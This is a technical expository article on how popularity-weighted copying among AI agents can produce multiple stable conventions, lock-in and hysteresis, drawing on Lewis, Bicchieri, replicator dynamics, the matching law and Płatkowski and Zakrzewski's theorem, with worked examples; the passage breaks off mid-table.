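# Popularity-weighted imitation among AI agents: multiple stable conventions, lock-in and detection

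## Background: strategies, conventions and copying in a population

Popularity-weighted imitation is copying in which an agent's chance of adopting a strategy depends on both how many others already use it and how well it works. AI agents may copy in this way. An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model (a system that produces text by predicting it), that chooses and carries out the steps of a task without a person approving each one. Suppose that thousands of these agents pass half-finished jobs to one another, and that either of two formats would work for the handover. An agent that receives a job in the other format loses time converting it, so each agent does better when the others use the same format. New agents join every week and choose a format based on how common it is and how well it seems to work. After a year, nearly all the agents use the same format. It may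 be the worse of the two, and it may have become common only because the first few hundred agents happened to pick it.

The question is whether AI agents in real use could end up in that position, and whether anyone would be able to tell.

### A game with two ways to match

Call the formats A and B. In game theory each is a strategy, meaning an option open to a player. A strategy's share, written p, is the fraction of the population using it at a given time. Its payoff, written v, is the average return from using it against the current population. Suppose two agents who both use A earn 4 each, two who both use B earn 3 each, and two who mismatch earn 1 each.

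If agents meet at random and p is the share of A, a user of A meets another user of A with probability p, and the payoffs are:

v(A) = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

v(B) = 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

This is a coordination game, meaning that the players can fit their choices together in more than one way and all gain from doing so. It has three equilibria, states in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the rest keep theirs. Two of these are everyone using A and everyone using B. An agent that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 4 to 1 in the first case and from 3 to 1 in the second. All the agents would prefer that everyone used A, but no single agent can move the population there from B. The third equilibrium is at a share of 40% A, where both strategies give a payoff of 2.2 and no agent gains by switching.

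### What makes a regularity a convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how language could rest on convention when nobody had ever explicitly agreed on it. He started from coordination problems like the one above. He first roughly defined a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. They have this preference because the situation is a coordination problem and conforming solves it.

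In one of his examples, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller rings back while the other waits. A rule that the older party rings back would have served almost as well. Each call restored in this way gave people more reason to expect the same next time, so the residents' rule lasted for about a decade, until the cutoffs ended.

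Lewis later tightened the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the revised version requires that everyone has roughly the same preferences, that everyone wants any last holdout to conform too, and that there is an incompatible regularity everyone would want to follow if the others did. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis finally allowed for occasional exceptions.

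A convention can be worse than its alternatives. Lewis borrowed a case from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but only rabbits if they split up. Always splitting up is a convention because no hunter gains by hunting stag alone, even though they would all do better by cooperating. By the same reasoning, "everyone uses B" is as much a convention as "everyone uses A".

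Lewis's conditions require knowledge, preferences and expectations. It is not obvious that a language model has any of these, so it is unclear whether a population of programs can have conventions in his sense. Several philosophers thought the conditions too demanding even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. The language is surely conventional, even though its speakers know of no alternative. Ruth Millikan went further and dropped the requirement of rationality, so that even people who conform without reflection can have conventions. She defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent, so that if earlier instances had been different, later ones would have been different too.

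A convention among AI agents can be defined as a regularity that most agents follow because the others follow it, where another regularity could have served. This keeps the structure of Lewis's definition but makes no assumptions about the agents' psychology. Existing definitions are similar. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) describes a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has more than one equilibrium. For populations of language models, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defines it as the outcome everyone expects where two or more equivalent actions are possible, and calls a convention emergent if it arises without any central institution. The reply adds that other researchers relax the requirement that the actions be equivalent. The game with payoffs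 of 4 and 3 relaxes it too.

The important word in the definition is "because". Agents can behave alike for other reasons, and the way to tell these apart is to ask what an agent would do if the others changed. The philosopher Bicchieri (2017), in *Diagnosing Norms*, sorts human practices on this basis. People open umbrellas when it rains, each for their own sake, and would carry on if everybody else stopped. That is a habit, and when many people share it Bicchieri calls it a custom. A social norm depends on others in two ways: people follow it on condition that most others do and that most others think they ought to, often with disapproval or punishment for those who don't. A convention needs only the first condition. An agent that uses B among users of A pays for it in lost time, and nobody has to reproach it. (Lewis argued that conventions tend to turn into norms, since breaking one lets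 other people down. Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough to make normativity part of what a convention is.)

Agents can also match because a common controller instructs them to. If one company runs all the agents and tells each of them to use A, they will all use A without having a convention, because each would keep using A even if all the others switched. A practice can be both enforced and conventional. The highway patrol punishes American drivers who do not keep to the right, but Lewis still considered the practice a convention, because a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, whatever the police did. An instruction can also become a convention. Lewis imagined four campers who agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and one of them has been replaced by a man who never heard of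 it, but each still searches in his own direction to have the ground to himself. Similarly, a format could stay in use after the instruction that introduced it is gone.

Agents that run on the same language model may all favour A only because of their shared training, which would be closer to a custom than to a convention. Bicchieri notes that a custom can look identical to a practice that depends on what others do, and that telling them apart means changing what people believe about others and seeing whether their own behaviour changes. Both points seem to apply to agents too.

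Bicchieri also distinguishes coordination from imitation. When two people want to match, each cares what the other expects, but a person who copies a celebrity's shoes does not need the celebrity to expect anything. The format example involves both, since matching is beneficial and newcomers copy. The distinction matters because copying can make a population uniform even where matching brings no benefit.

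### Copying as an equation

Knowing that two conventions are possible does not tell us which one a population will reach. For that we need a rule for how shares change, and the usual baseline is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give it for any number of strategies. The growth rate of a strategy, relative to its present share, equals its payoff minus the average payoff in the population. With two strategies this becomes

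dp/dt = p(1 − p)(v(A) − v(B))

where dp/dt is the speed at which the share of A is changing. With the payoffs above, v(A) − v(B) is 5p − 2, so

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5p − 2)

| Share of A | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Rate of change in A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.8 | −0.135 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.4 | −0.105 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.125 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.2 | +0.225 |
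| 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

(The payoff of A in the first row, and of B in the last, is what a single agent trying it would earn.)

The population is at rest when 0%, 40% or 100% of agents use A. The states at 0% and 100% are locally stable, meaning that the population returns to them after a small disturbance. If a few agents try A in a population of B users, they earn about 1 while the others earn about 3, and A dies out again. B likewise dies out if a few agents try it in a population of A users. At 40%, a small push in either direction grows. This share is the tipping point, where the population changes from moving towards one stable state to moving towards the other. The starting points that lead to a stable state form its basin of attraction. The basin of "everyone uses B" contains all shares below 40%, and the basin of "everyone uses A" contains all shares above 40%. Two otherwise identical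 populations that start at 39% and 41% therefore settle on different conventions.

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, apart from the trivial case in which nothing moves, two strategies under this equation have only three possible outcomes: one drives out the other, they settle into a stable mixture, or, as here, each is stable once established. They also prove that an equilibrium is locally stable if any agent deviating from it alone would do strictly worse. The word "strictly" matters because the 40% point is also an equilibrium, yet no population would stay there for long.

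No finite advantage is enough for a few users of A to spread it, because the tipping point falls as A improves but never reaches zero, as long as a mismatch pays less than matching on B. When a mismatch pays both sides the same, the tipping point is the loss from being the only one to leave B, divided by the sum of that loss and the equivalent loss for A. Here it is 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. If two users of A earned 10 instead of 4, it would fall to 2/(9 + 2), about 18%.

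Moving from B to A also lowers the average payoff at first. Across the whole population, the average is 3 − 4p + 5p², where p is A's share. It falls from 3 to 2.2 as p rises to 40% and does not return to 3 until p reaches 80%. Until then, the average agent is worse off than before the change began, even though completing the change would leave everyone better off.

The replicator equation is most naturally read as a biological model in which successful types leave more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Young's doubt that it describes people, who act on beliefs and desires. One reply is to derive the equation from imitation, as *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) does briefly. Every agent plays one game against a random partner. Then one randomly chosen agent compares its earnings with those of another randomly chosen agent. If the other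 earned more, the first copies its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their earnings divided by the largest possible difference between users of the two strategies.

In the format game, that largest difference is 3. A user of B that has just mismatched and earned 1 always copies a user of A that earned 4. A user of B that earned 3 copies that same user of A one time in three. A user of A that earned 1 copies a user of B that earned 3 two times in three. Adding up these flows, weighted by how often each meeting occurs, gives a rate of change in p of p(1 − p)(5p − 2)/3 for a very large population. This is the replicator equation at a third of the speed, with the same tipping point.

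Popularity helps a strategy spread in two ways. Agents encounter a common strategy more often, which gives the leading factor p, and in a coordination game a common strategy also earns a higher payoff. Under this rule, agents do not prefer a strategy for being common. Other copying rules add that preference by raising the strategy's share to a power, and they can behave quite differently. Fontanari's result also requires a large population in which any two agents can meet, and a copying probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The Fermi rule, a popular alternative, breaks that proportionality and does not lead to the replicator equation.

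### From the model to deployed agents

A deployed agent does real work for a person or an organisation, rather than playing a game set up by a researcher. Deployed agents are hard to count because a firm may run ten thousand copies of an agent under one set of instructions. If the firm chooses the format for all of them, they are closer to one agent than to ten thousand. The share of agents using a format is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chooses it.

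For the format story to come true among deployed agents, and to matter, five things have to hold.

1. Copying happens. Agents, or the people who configure them, must be able to see what others do and adopt it. If every agent takes its format from a fixed instruction, the equation has nothing to describe.

2. The response is strong enough. What the others do must weigh enough to overcome whatever preference the agents already have. If A paid more than B even when rare, the tipping point would vanish and every population with some users of A would end up at A. Researchers have measured how closely language models follow a majority, and the strength of that pull decides whether there is one stable state or more.

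3. The state lasts. The replicator equation has no chance events in it, so a population at a stable end stays there for ever. Real populations are finite, and their agents make mistakes and get replaced. Lock-in means that a population persists in one stable state although another is available and the original cause of the choice has gone, and how long it persists is a separate question from whether the state is stable.

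4. The convention does harm. Using B costs each agent a quarter of what it could earn, which may or may not be worth anyone's trouble. The more worrying conventions could be ones that suit the agents and hurt somebody else. Lewis's own examples include firms that never discuss prices but all follow the same price leader, a convention that works well for the firms.

5. Someone can detect it. Nearly universal use of B is what one would see if B were a convention. It is also what one would see if B were simply better for the job, or if a developer had told every agent to use it.

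## Copying by payoff and popularity: the rule and the matching law

Under the replicator equation, agents have no taste for popularity. Płatkowski and Zakrzewski (2012), in *Game Dynamics for Players with Social and Material Preferences*, gave popularity a place of its own in the copying rule. They assign each strategy an attractiveness, u, which depends on its share p and its payoff v:

u = p^a × v^b

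The popularity exponent, a, sets how much agents respond to a strategy's share, and the payoff exponent, b, sets how much they respond to its payoff. Both range from 0 to 1. At 0, the share (or payoff) has no effect, since any positive number to the power 0 is 1. At 1, doubling the share (or payoff) doubles the strategy's attractiveness. Between these values, returns diminish. With a = 0.5, for example, a strategy needs four times as many users to become twice as attractive.

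### From the rule to a resting state

Agents reconsider their strategies at random moments, all at the same average rate. An agent that reconsiders switches to a strategy with a probability proportional to that strategy's attractiveness. The population is so large that random variation in individual choices averages out.

With two strategies, the change in A's share is the flow of agents into A minus the flow out. A fraction 1 − p of the agents use B, and they switch to A at a rate proportional to u(A). A fraction p use A, and they switch to B at a rate proportional to u(B). Leaving out a constant that only affects the speed,

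dp/dt = (1 − p)u(A) − p u(B)

If U is the total attractiveness, u(A) + u(B), the same equation reads

dp/dt = U(u(A)/U − p)

So A gains users whenever its share of total attractiveness is larger than its share of the population. The second form holds for any number of strategies. With a = b = 1, it reduces to the replicator equation.

The shares stop changing when the two flows cancel, which requires u/p to be the same for both strategies. Writing p1 and p2 for the two shares and v1 and v2 for the payoffs, this gives (p1/p2)^(1 − a) = (v1/v2)^b, and therefore, for a below 1,

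p1/p2 = (v1/v2)^s, where s = b/(1 − a)

The number s is the sensitivity. It measures how strongly the ratio of shares at rest responds to the ratio of payoffs. Suppose, to keep things simple, that A always pays 4 and B always pays 3, whatever the other agents do:

| a | b | s | Share of A at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 64% |
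| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 95% |

Płatkowski and Zakrzewski use the term "polymorphic equilibrium" for a resting state in which several strategies coexist. Agents keep switching strategies, but the flows in each direction balance. This state need not be an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense. In this table, for example, users of A still earn more than users of B, so any user of B would gain by switching to A.

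The second and third rows have the same resting state, although agents ignore popularity in one and respond to it in the other. An observer therefore could not tell these two populations apart from the final shares alone. The observer would have to change how popular a strategy appeared to be and watch how the agents responded.

The rule's prediction also depends on where the payoff scale starts. With s = 5, adding 10 to both payoffs, making them 14 for A and 13 for B, lowers the share of A at rest from 81% to 59%. The same change would not affect the replicator equation, which uses only the difference between payoffs. Anyone who applies the attractiveness rule to real agents therefore has to decide what a payoff of zero means.

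### Pigeons and the matching law

Płatkowski and Zakrzewski identify s with a quantity that psychologists had been measuring for decades. The quantity goes back to an experiment that Herrnstein reported in 1961 in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency*. Three hungry pigeons could peck a red key or a white key, and occasionally a peck gave them a few seconds of access to grain. Each key had its own timer, which made food available at unpredictable intervals. Together the keys supplied food every 1.5 minutes on average, and Herrnstein varied each key's share. Sometimes each key supplied food about every 3 minutes, and at other times one supplied it about every 1.8 minutes and the other about every 9.

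The share of pecks that a bird gave to a key matched the share of food it got there to within about 8%, a relationship psychologists call the matching law. But it held only because no peck could earn food in the first 1.5 seconds after a bird changed keys. When Herrnstein removed this delay, two birds that were getting about 66% of their food from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Herrnstein argued that switching now sometimes earned food immediately, so the birds switched often and divided their pecks more evenly.

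Other researchers have since seen matching in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans, according to *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*. But *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* notes that strict matching appears consistently only in tasks like Herrnstein's, where a reward, once due, stays available until the animal collects it. Occasionally visiting the poorer key makes sense in these tasks, because food will eventually be available there.

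To describe the departures from strict matching, psychologists use a generalised law with two adjustable numbers:

B1/B2 = c × (R1/R2)^s

B1 and B2 are the rates of responding to the two options, and R1 and R2 are the rates of reward from them. The factor c is a bias towards one option that is unrelated to reward, such as a preference for the left-hand key. The exponent s is the sensitivity, and strict matching means that c and s both equal 1. Płatkowski and Zakrzewski's resting condition has the same form with no bias, so it predicts equal shares whenever payoffs are equal.

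Sensitivities below 1, called undermatching, are common. Taylor, Tevis and Morris (2026), in *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, put the typical value for non-human animals at about 0.8. An animal with that sensitivity gives about 64% of its responses to an option that yields twice the reward, compared with 67% under strict matching. Results for people vary more. In *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia*, the control group had a sensitivity of 0.37 when choosing between two decks. At that sensitivity, a deck that yields twice the reward would get about 56% of choices.

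### What the shared equation does and doesn't show

Herrnstein's pigeons were each alone in a box, with no other pigeon to copy. He thought a pigeon pecked at each key at a rate proportional to the food from that key, without comparing the two keys. Matching follows from this by arithmetic. Finding the same equation in a population of copiers is therefore no evidence that a similar process occurs inside each copier.

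Work on how groups divide themselves between two sources of reward offers a closer comparison. In ecologists' ideal free distribution model, the ratio of foragers at two sites equals the ratio of the resources they obtain there. *Group choice* describes this as formally analogous to the matching law, except that it applies to a group. In *Human Group Choice* (2002), three experiments with college students found group sensitivities between 0.59 and 0.86, so these groups undermatched too.

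But *Group choice and individual choices* (2002) reports that a group's sensitivity differed from that of its members. Sharing points evenly produced near-matching, while handing them out by chance produced more undermatching. Groups and individuals may also differ in flying birds. The model in *Behavioral Lateralization and Optimal Route Choice in Flying Budgerigars* predicts that a flock choosing between two openings will follow the simple matching law, although the individual birds respond more than proportionally to the difference between the openings.

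The measured sensitivities also can't be used directly in the copying model, because they describe responses to a different quantity. In the matching law, R is the total reward from an option. In the copying model, v is the average return per user, so the total reward from a strategy is proportional to p × v. If a population had a sensitivity of 0.8 to total reward, its shares would satisfy p1/p2 = (p1v1/p2v2)^0.8. Solving for the shares gives p1/p2 = (v1/v2)^4, a sensitivity of 4 to the payoff per user. The difference matters because a two-strategy game of this kind has only one stable mixture when s is below 1, but can have more when s is above 1.

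### Popularity exponents below, at and above 1

The effect of the exponent a on rare strategies is easiest to see when payoffs are equal. The table gives the chance that an agent choosing between two strategies with equal payoffs, in proportion to their attractiveness, picks the one with a given share.

| Share of the strategy | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
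| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% |

At a = 1 the rule is neutral. Agents adopt each strategy exactly as often as they would by copying a random peer, so only payoffs change how common each strategy is.

When a is below 1, popularity gets less than proportional weight, so agents adopt a rare strategy more often than its share warrants. This protects rare strategies even when the rule makes popular ones more attractive. The growth rate of a strategy per existing user is p^(a − 1) × v^b − U. With a = 0.5, the factor p^(a − 1) is 10 when the share p is 1% and 100 when it is 0.01%. Any strategy with a positive payoff therefore gains users once its share is small enough. The protection is strongest at a = 0, where agents ignore popularity.

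In the format game, the payoffs are 1 + 3p for A and 3 − 2p for B. With a = b = 0.5, the population settles at about 62% A from any starting point where both formats are in use, instead of ending up entirely on one format. Neither convention can become universal, because newcomers keep reviving whichever format is rare. At most, a population that follows this rule could get stuck in a mixture dominated by one format, and only if s is high enough to allow several stable mixtures.

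Above 1, copying is conformist, meaning that agents adopt the majority strategy even more often than its share warrants. Płatkowski and Zakrzewski leave this range out, but their equation still works there. Take a = 2 and b = 0, so that payoffs play no part at all:

dp/dt = (1 − p)p² − p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The share of A falls if it starts below 50% and rises if it starts above. Both uniform populations are stable, even though the payoffs are equal and matching brings no benefit. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2024), in *Social learning with complex contagion*, get the same equation, apart from the speed, when they switch off payoffs in their model and set the exponent to 2. In their model, each agent draws a random threshold and considers switching only if the share of the other strategy among the peers it observes reaches that threshold. The exponent is 1 if all thresholds are equally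 likely, and above 1 if high thresholds are more likely.

Small differences in how agents gather information can decide whether a population is above or below 1. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, imagine an agent that meets five others, of whom one uses strategy 1, two use strategy 2 and two use strategy 3. If the agent lists the strategies it met and picks one at random, each has a one-in-three chance, which favours rare strategies. If it considers only the most common strategies it met, strategy 1 has no chance, which favours common ones. Similarly, a software agent that reads a plain list of the tools its peers use might favour rare tools, while one that sees the list sorted by number of users might favour common tools.

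### Other ways of copying

Several other rules also lead agents to follow one another, and it is easy to confuse them with this one.

If agents simply imitate the best earner they can see, the format game could lose its tipping point. Suppose 50 agents out of 1,000 use A. Two or three of them will probably be paired with another A user and earn 4, the highest possible payoff. If every agent can see the top earner and copies it, A spreads at once, even though A users earn less on average than B users. Under Fontanari's rule, where each agent looks at only one random peer, the tipping point stays at 40%.

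Researchers on cultural evolution, including Boyd and Richerson, use the term "conformist transmission" for a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority, which corresponds here to *a* > 1. Henrich and Boyd (2001) combined it with copying of successful individuals to explain why people go to the trouble of punishing those who don't cooperate. Płatkowski and Zakrzewski mention that work as a forerunner of their own, although the exponents they allow never produce a conformist population.

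In the word-of-mouth learning that Ellison and Fudenberg studied in the 1990s, agents ask a few others how well their choices turned out and then copy whichever choice did better. Popularity matters only because an agent is more likely to hear about a common choice, and may not hear about a rare one at all. With small samples, the whole population can end up making the same choice, often the better one.

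Information cascades are different again, because popularity serves as evidence. Agents choose one after another. Each has some private information about which option is better and sees the earlier choices, but not the reasons for them. If the first two choose A, the third may reasonably choose A too, even if its own information points to B. Every later agent is in the same position, so a long run of identical choices may rest on what the first two knew. The agents gain nothing from matching, and a little reliable public information can reverse the run. A coordination convention would survive the same information, since each agent would still lose by changing alone.

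### How a worse strategy survives

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy has a higher payoff whatever the rest of the population does. In the format game, neither format is dominated, because B is the better choice when most others use it. If copying is neutral towards popularity, dominated strategies die out, because a strategy with a higher payoff always grows faster per user, however rare it is. Mertikopoulos and Viossat trace this result to work from 1980 and 1990.

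They then show that the result fails once copying favours common strategies. In their simplest case, one strategy always has a payoff of 1 and the other always has a slightly lower payoff. The worse strategy takes over completely if it starts with a clear majority and the gap in payoffs is small enough.

The proof doesn't show how large the gap can be, but the attractiveness rule provides an example. Suppose A always has a payoff of 4 and B a payoff of 3, with a = 2 and b = 1. If p is the share of agents using A, the flows balance when 4p = 3(1 − p), or p ≈ 43%. This balance is unstable, so if more than 57% of the agents use B, everyone ends up using it. Even if A's payoff were ten times B's, everyone would still end up using B if its starting share were above 91%. The agents stay with B only because of how they copy. The usual explanation for a bad convention, that an agent would lose too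 much by switching alone, doesn't apply here, because a lone user of A would get the full payoff immediately.

The result can also be good. In the prisoner's dilemma, helping is dominated because each player earns more by not helping, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both help than if neither does. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin simulated a version in which helping costs 2 and gives the other player 5, with 2,500 agents who each observed 500 others. With an exponent of 1, helping disappeared from every starting point they tried. With an exponent of 2, it disappeared when 60% or fewer helped at the start, but when 80% did, everyone ended up helping. With an exponent of 0.5, the population settled at between 22% and 24% helpers, whatever share helped at the start.

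A dominated strategy also survives as a minority in one of Mertikopoulos and Viossat's examples. An agent looks for someone who uses a different strategy from its own and gives up after two tries. Users of a common strategy are more likely to need the second try, so they find each alternative more often relative to its share of the population, which favours rare strategies. The worse strategy survives if its payoff is more than half the better one's. It keeps 20% of the population if its payoff is two thirds of the better one's, and a third of the population if its payoff is 80% of the better one's.

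All of these examples need agents that sometimes switch to a strategy with a lower payoff than their current one. An agent might do this because it sees a strategy doing well and copies it without checking its own results. If agents switch only when the new strategy has a higher payoff, and there are just two strategies, the dominated one dies out however strongly agents favour popular choices. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that with more strategies, dominated ones can survive even when agents make this comparison, in games where the strategies' shares never settle down. In their simulations of rock-paper-scissors with an added, slightly worse copy of scissors, the worse copy can persist as the population goes round in cycles.

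## When more than one mixture is stable

When a is below 1 and both formats always have positive payoffs, neither can take over completely. But a population could still get stuck with over 90% of its agents using the worse format, if that mixture and a better one are both stable. Whether two such mixtures exist depends on the payoffs and the sensitivity s.

### The theorem for two strategies

Płatkowski and Zakrzewski state a theorem, which Płatkowski had proved in 2010, for agents who meet in pairs and choose between two strategies. Every payoff in the game has to be above zero. The theorem concerns resting states in which both strategies are in use:

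- There is always at least one such state, and there are never more than three.
- If s is at most 1, there is exactly one.
- If there is only one, the population reaches it from every starting point at which both strategies are in use.
- If there are three, the outer two are locally stable and the middle one is unstable, which makes it the tipping point between them.

(Exactly two states can occur only on the borderline between one and three.)

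The proof works by counting. At rest, p1/p2 = (v1/v2)^s. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and subtracting gives a quantity that is zero at rest:

G = s ln(v1/v2) − ln(p1/p2)

The first term measures how far the payoffs favour strategy 1, and the second measures how far strategy 1 is already ahead. When G is positive, strategy 1 has fewer users than its payoff can support, so its share grows. When G is negative, its share shrinks.

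When strategy 1 is very rare, ln(p1/p2) is a large negative number. The payoff term stays bounded because no payoff is zero, so G is positive. When strategy 1 is very common, the logarithm is large and positive, so G is negative. G must therefore cross zero downward at least once in between. If it crosses again, it must cross upward and then downward once more. Downward crossings are stable because strategy 1's share grows just below them and shrinks just above them. Upward crossings are unstable because the population moves away from them on both sides.

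G crosses zero at most three times because it turns at most twice. Its slope is zero only where the ratio p1/p2 solves a certain quadratic equation, and a quadratic has at most two solutions.

The value s = 1 matters because, in games between pairs, a 1% rise in the ratio of shares raises the ratio of payoffs by less than 1%, however valuable it is to match. When s is at or below 1, the first term of G always rises more slowly than the second, so G falls throughout and crosses zero once.

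Three resting states are possible only if the product of the two payoffs for matching is larger than the product of the two payoffs for mismatching. Otherwise, strategy 1's payoff never rises relative to strategy 2's as strategy 1 becomes more common, and there is one resting state at any s. In the format game, the products are 4 × 3 = 12 and 1 × 1 = 1, so three states are possible.

### The format game at different sensitivities

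Write z for the ratio of A users to B users. The payoffs 1 + 3p and 3 − 2p then have the ratio (4z + 1)/(z + 3), and the resting states solve

z = ((4z + 1)/(z + 3))^s

At s = 1 this becomes z² − z − 1 = 0. Its only positive solution is about 1.618, which is the 62% share of A found earlier. At s = 3 it becomes

z⁴ − 55z³ − 21z² + 15z − 1 = 0

which has three positive solutions, at about 0.0765, 0.310 and 55.4. To check them, compare the last two columns of this table, which should agree:

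| Share of A | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Ratio of payoffs, cubed | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 1.21 | 2.86 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 23.7% | 1.71 | 2.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 98.2% | 3.95 | 1.04 | 55 | 55 |

A population that starts with 20% of its agents on A drifts down to 7%, while an otherwise identical one that starts with 30% climbs to 98%. The average payoff is about 2.74 in the first state and 3.90 in the second, so agents in the first state earn about 30% less.

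A low sensitivity can leave the agents worse off. At s = 1 the population can't get stuck with mostly B, but its single resting state has an average payoff of only 2.44, which is lower than the payoff in the poor state at s = 3. With 62% of agents on one format and 38% on the other, nearly half of all meetings are mismatches.

The number and position of the resting states change with s as follows:

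| s | Stable state with mostly B | Tipping point | Stable state with mostly A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 62% A |
| 2 | none | none | 91% A |
| 2.8 | 13% A | 17% A | 98% A |
| 3 | 7% A | 24% A | 98% A |
| 4 | 1.5% A | 32% A | 99.6% A |
| 10 | 0.002% A | 38% A | over 99.99% A |
| Replicator equation | 0% A | 40% A | 100% A |

The second stable state appears at s ≈ 2.79, with about 15% of agents on A. If agents respond fully to payoffs (b = 1), this requires a popularity exponent of about 0.64. The theorem guarantees a single state only up to s = 1, but the format game keeps a single state well beyond that. A 1% rise in its ratio of shares never raises the ratio of payoffs by more than about 0.55%, so G falls across the whole range of shares until s reaches about 1.8. At higher s, G rises over part of that range, but that part stays above zero until s reaches 2.79.

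Just beyond this threshold, the poor state is fragile. At s = 2.8, moving four of every hundred agents from B to A would push the population past the tipping point, while at s = 4 it would take about thirty.

When a is below 1, the attractiveness rule's tipping point is always below the replicator equation's 40%. Under the replicator equation, A gains users only when its payoff is higher than B's, which happens above 40%. The same is true of any rule under which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) points out, for a game with three strategies, that all such rules share the same resting mixtures, namely those with equal payoffs. The attractiveness rule with a below 1 favours rare strategies, so A can gain users even when its payoff is lower. At s = 3, A starts to gain on B at 24%, where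 its users earn 1.71 and users of B earn 2.53. As s grows, this advantage weakens and the tipping point approaches 40%.

A temporary change in s can also have a lasting effect. Suppose a population sits at 7% A with s = 3, and s then falls slowly to 2.7, perhaps because agents start to see less of what their peers do. The poor state moves up to about 15% and then vanishes, and the population climbs to 97% or 98%. If s goes back to 3, the population stays there. This is called hysteresis, which means that the current state depends on past conditions as well as present ones.

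### Three strategies, and groups of three

The counting argument no longer applies with three strategies, so Płatkowski and Zakrzewski work through an example with strategies X, Y and Z. Two agents who both play X earn 2 each, two who both play Y or both play Z earn 3 each, and two who play different strategies earn 1 each.

At s = 1 there is one mixture, with 27% of agents using X and 37% using each of the others. At s = 2 there is still one, with 17% and 41.5%. Somewhere between 2.15 and 2.30, the even split between Y and Z stops being stable. At s = 3, the stable mixtures have about 5% of agents on X, 6% on Y and 90% on Z, or the same with Y and Z exchanged. The even split still exists as a resting state, with 8% on X and 46% on each of the others, but any small imbalance grows. (The shares quoted for the paper's plotted run, about 13%, 22% and 65%, don't satisfy the resting equations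 at s = 3. They fit an s of about 2.3.)

Y and Z are equally good, so this is a nearly pure case of history determining the convention. In the simulation, the population first moved towards the even split and stayed near it for a while before shifting to one side. Someone who stopped watching early might have mistaken the even split for the final state.

X, the worse format, never becomes the main one at s = 3. A stable state with mostly X appears only when s exceeds about 5.1. At sensitivities between these values, chance decides between equally good formats, but X still does not become the main one.

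With three strategies, a population may also never settle. Platkowski and Zakrzewski (2011), in *Asymptotically stable equilibrium and limit cycles in the Rock–Paper–Scissors game*, found that popularity-weighted copying can make the strategies' shares cycle indefinitely in a general version of the game. In the standard version, all three strategies coexist stably.

Increasing the number of players can matter more than increasing the number of strategies, because it removes the guarantee at s = 1. Suppose jobs need three agents, each using A or B. The resting states in one such game solve, at s = 1,

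z = (5z² + z + 1)/(z² + 2z/3 + 16/3)

This simplifies to 3z³ − 13z² + 13z − 3 = 0, with solutions 1/3, 1 and 3. The population has stable states at 25% and 75% A and a tipping point at 50%. Płatkowski and Zakrzewski list the payoffs in an order that doesn't produce this equation, but these payoffs do:

| Other two players | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 5 | 1 |
| One uses each | 1/2 | 1/3 |
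| Both use B | 1 | 16/3 |

Three agents who all agree get a high payoff, and any disagreement lowers everyone's payoff. As a format spreads, the chance that three agents agree on it grows much faster than the chance that two do, so a 1% rise in the ratio of shares can now raise the ratio of payoffs by more than 1%. In general, groups of n + 1 players can have at most 2n + 1 mixed resting states, which is five for groups of three and nineteen for groups of ten. A given game may have far fewer.

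Agents that ignore popularity and choose in proportion to payoff also have a sensitivity of 1, so two stable mixtures can arise without popularity-weighted copying.

Płatkowski and Zakrzewski prove that if a group's payoff is the sum of what each pair in it would earn, the game has the same resting states as the two-player game, with the same stability, however large the group. Their example is the public goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a common pool that is then multiplied and shared equally. With any number of players, it reduces to a two-player prisoner's dilemma and has at most three resting states. The result also applies to an agent that hands separate jobs to twenty partners, because its payoffs add up, but not to an agent that needs all twenty to use the same format for a single job.

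### The result depends on where zero is

When payoffs were constant, adding 10 to both only moved the resting share. In the format game, adding the same amount to every payoff can remove a stable state:

| Added to every payoff | Payoffs (match on A, match on B, mismatch) | Stable shares of A at s = 3 | Second stable state appears at |
|---|---|---|---|
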